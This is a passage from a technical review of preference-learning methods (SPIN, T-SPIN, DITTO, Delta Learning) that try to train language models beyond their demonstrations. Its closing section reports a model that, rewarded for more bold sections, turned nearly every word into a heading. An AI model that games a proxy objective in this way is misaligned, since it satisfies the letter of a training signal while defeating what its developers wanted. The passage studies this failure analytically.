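SPIN limits drift by penalizing distance from the previous round's model. Because that reference is updated every round, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. The demonstrations, which are the preferred answer in every comparison, keep the model close to the demonstrator. They stop doing this once the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, because the two rewards then cancel out whatever the model does, and the loss provides no gradient.

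Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. Their method trains the model to classify each answer separately as real or generated, which keeps the objective meaningful when real and generated answers are alike. They prove that the method converges to the distribution of the real answers. That distribution is also SPIN's limit, so their method reaches the same limit more reliably but doesn't raise it.

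*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents T-SPIN, which adds a third level to the ranking by placing the example first, the current model's answer second and the original model's answer last. When the current answer becomes similar to the example, the comparison between the two generated answers still provides a training signal. This comparison assumes that later answers are better, as T-REX does when it ranks attempts by time. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so training pushes the model away from the original answers instead of keeping it near them. With a quarter of the examples, T-SPIN did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. This shows that it can learn from less data, but doesn't show that the model outperformed the examples.

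#### A handful of examples from one person

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that adapts a model to one person's writing with fewer than ten examples. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on these examples. Then, in each round, it samples new answers from the model and ranks the person's examples above the new answers, and the new answers above all earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair an example with a current answer, 20% pair an example with an older answer, and 10% pair the model's answers from different rounds.

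Shaikh and colleagues adapt the D-REX theorem to show when the trained model π̂ will outperform the demonstrations D:

J(π\*) − E_D[r] > α·KL(π̂‖π\*) − α·KL(π̂‖π_ref)

Here KL is a divergence between two models, E_D[r] is the average true reward of the demonstrations, J is a model's expected reward minus α times its divergence from the reference, and π\* is the model that maximizes J. Substituting the known formula for π\* reduces the condition to E_π̂[r] > E_D[r], which is the lemma's conclusion. The lemma is therefore correct but doesn't help predict when a model will improve on its examples. DITTO also assumes that the demonstrator already maximizes expected reward, so no model could do better on average. A model could only beat a sample of demonstrations that happened to fall below the demonstrator's average.

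The experiments show that DITTO imitates people better than other methods do, but not that it writes better emails than those people. For 20 authors with seven training examples each, GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author, and DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods. In a study of email writing, 16 people preferred DITTO's output in 68.8% of its comparisons, against 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

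To limit drift, DITTO keeps the reference model fixed. When Shaikh and colleagues updated it every round, as SPIN does, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. Results also got worse after more than six rounds, probably because the model overfitted the few examples.

#### Leaving the top of the ranking open

SPIN and DITTO rank the person's examples above everything the model writes, so they would label the model's answer as worse even if it were better. T-REX does not automatically rank its demonstrations above the learner's output, and neither does the method in Geng, Ivison and colleagues' *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither smaller model was stronger than the one being trained. Nobody judged the answers, because Geng and colleagues assumed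 that the 3-billion-parameter model's were better, much as D-REX assumes that demonstrations with less noise are better.

The resulting model matched Tülu 3, an openly developed model whose training relied on answers from much larger models and on GPT-4o's judgements. In a separate test on weak answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.5 when it learned from comparisons, but fell to 56.1 when it instead copied the preferred answers. Ranked examples can therefore improve a language model beyond the quality of the examples. Unlike a T-REX agent, though, this model was already at least as good as its examples before this training.

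Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they defined a better answer as one with more sections under bold headings:

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

By that definition, the jump to 81.1 is a great success, since no preferred answer had more than three sections. The model achieved it by turning nearly every word into a heading, which DPO's reference model did not prevent. Someone who preferred three sections to two because the third was useful would consider the result absurd, but the comparisons included no answer with too many headings, so they did not penalize adding more.
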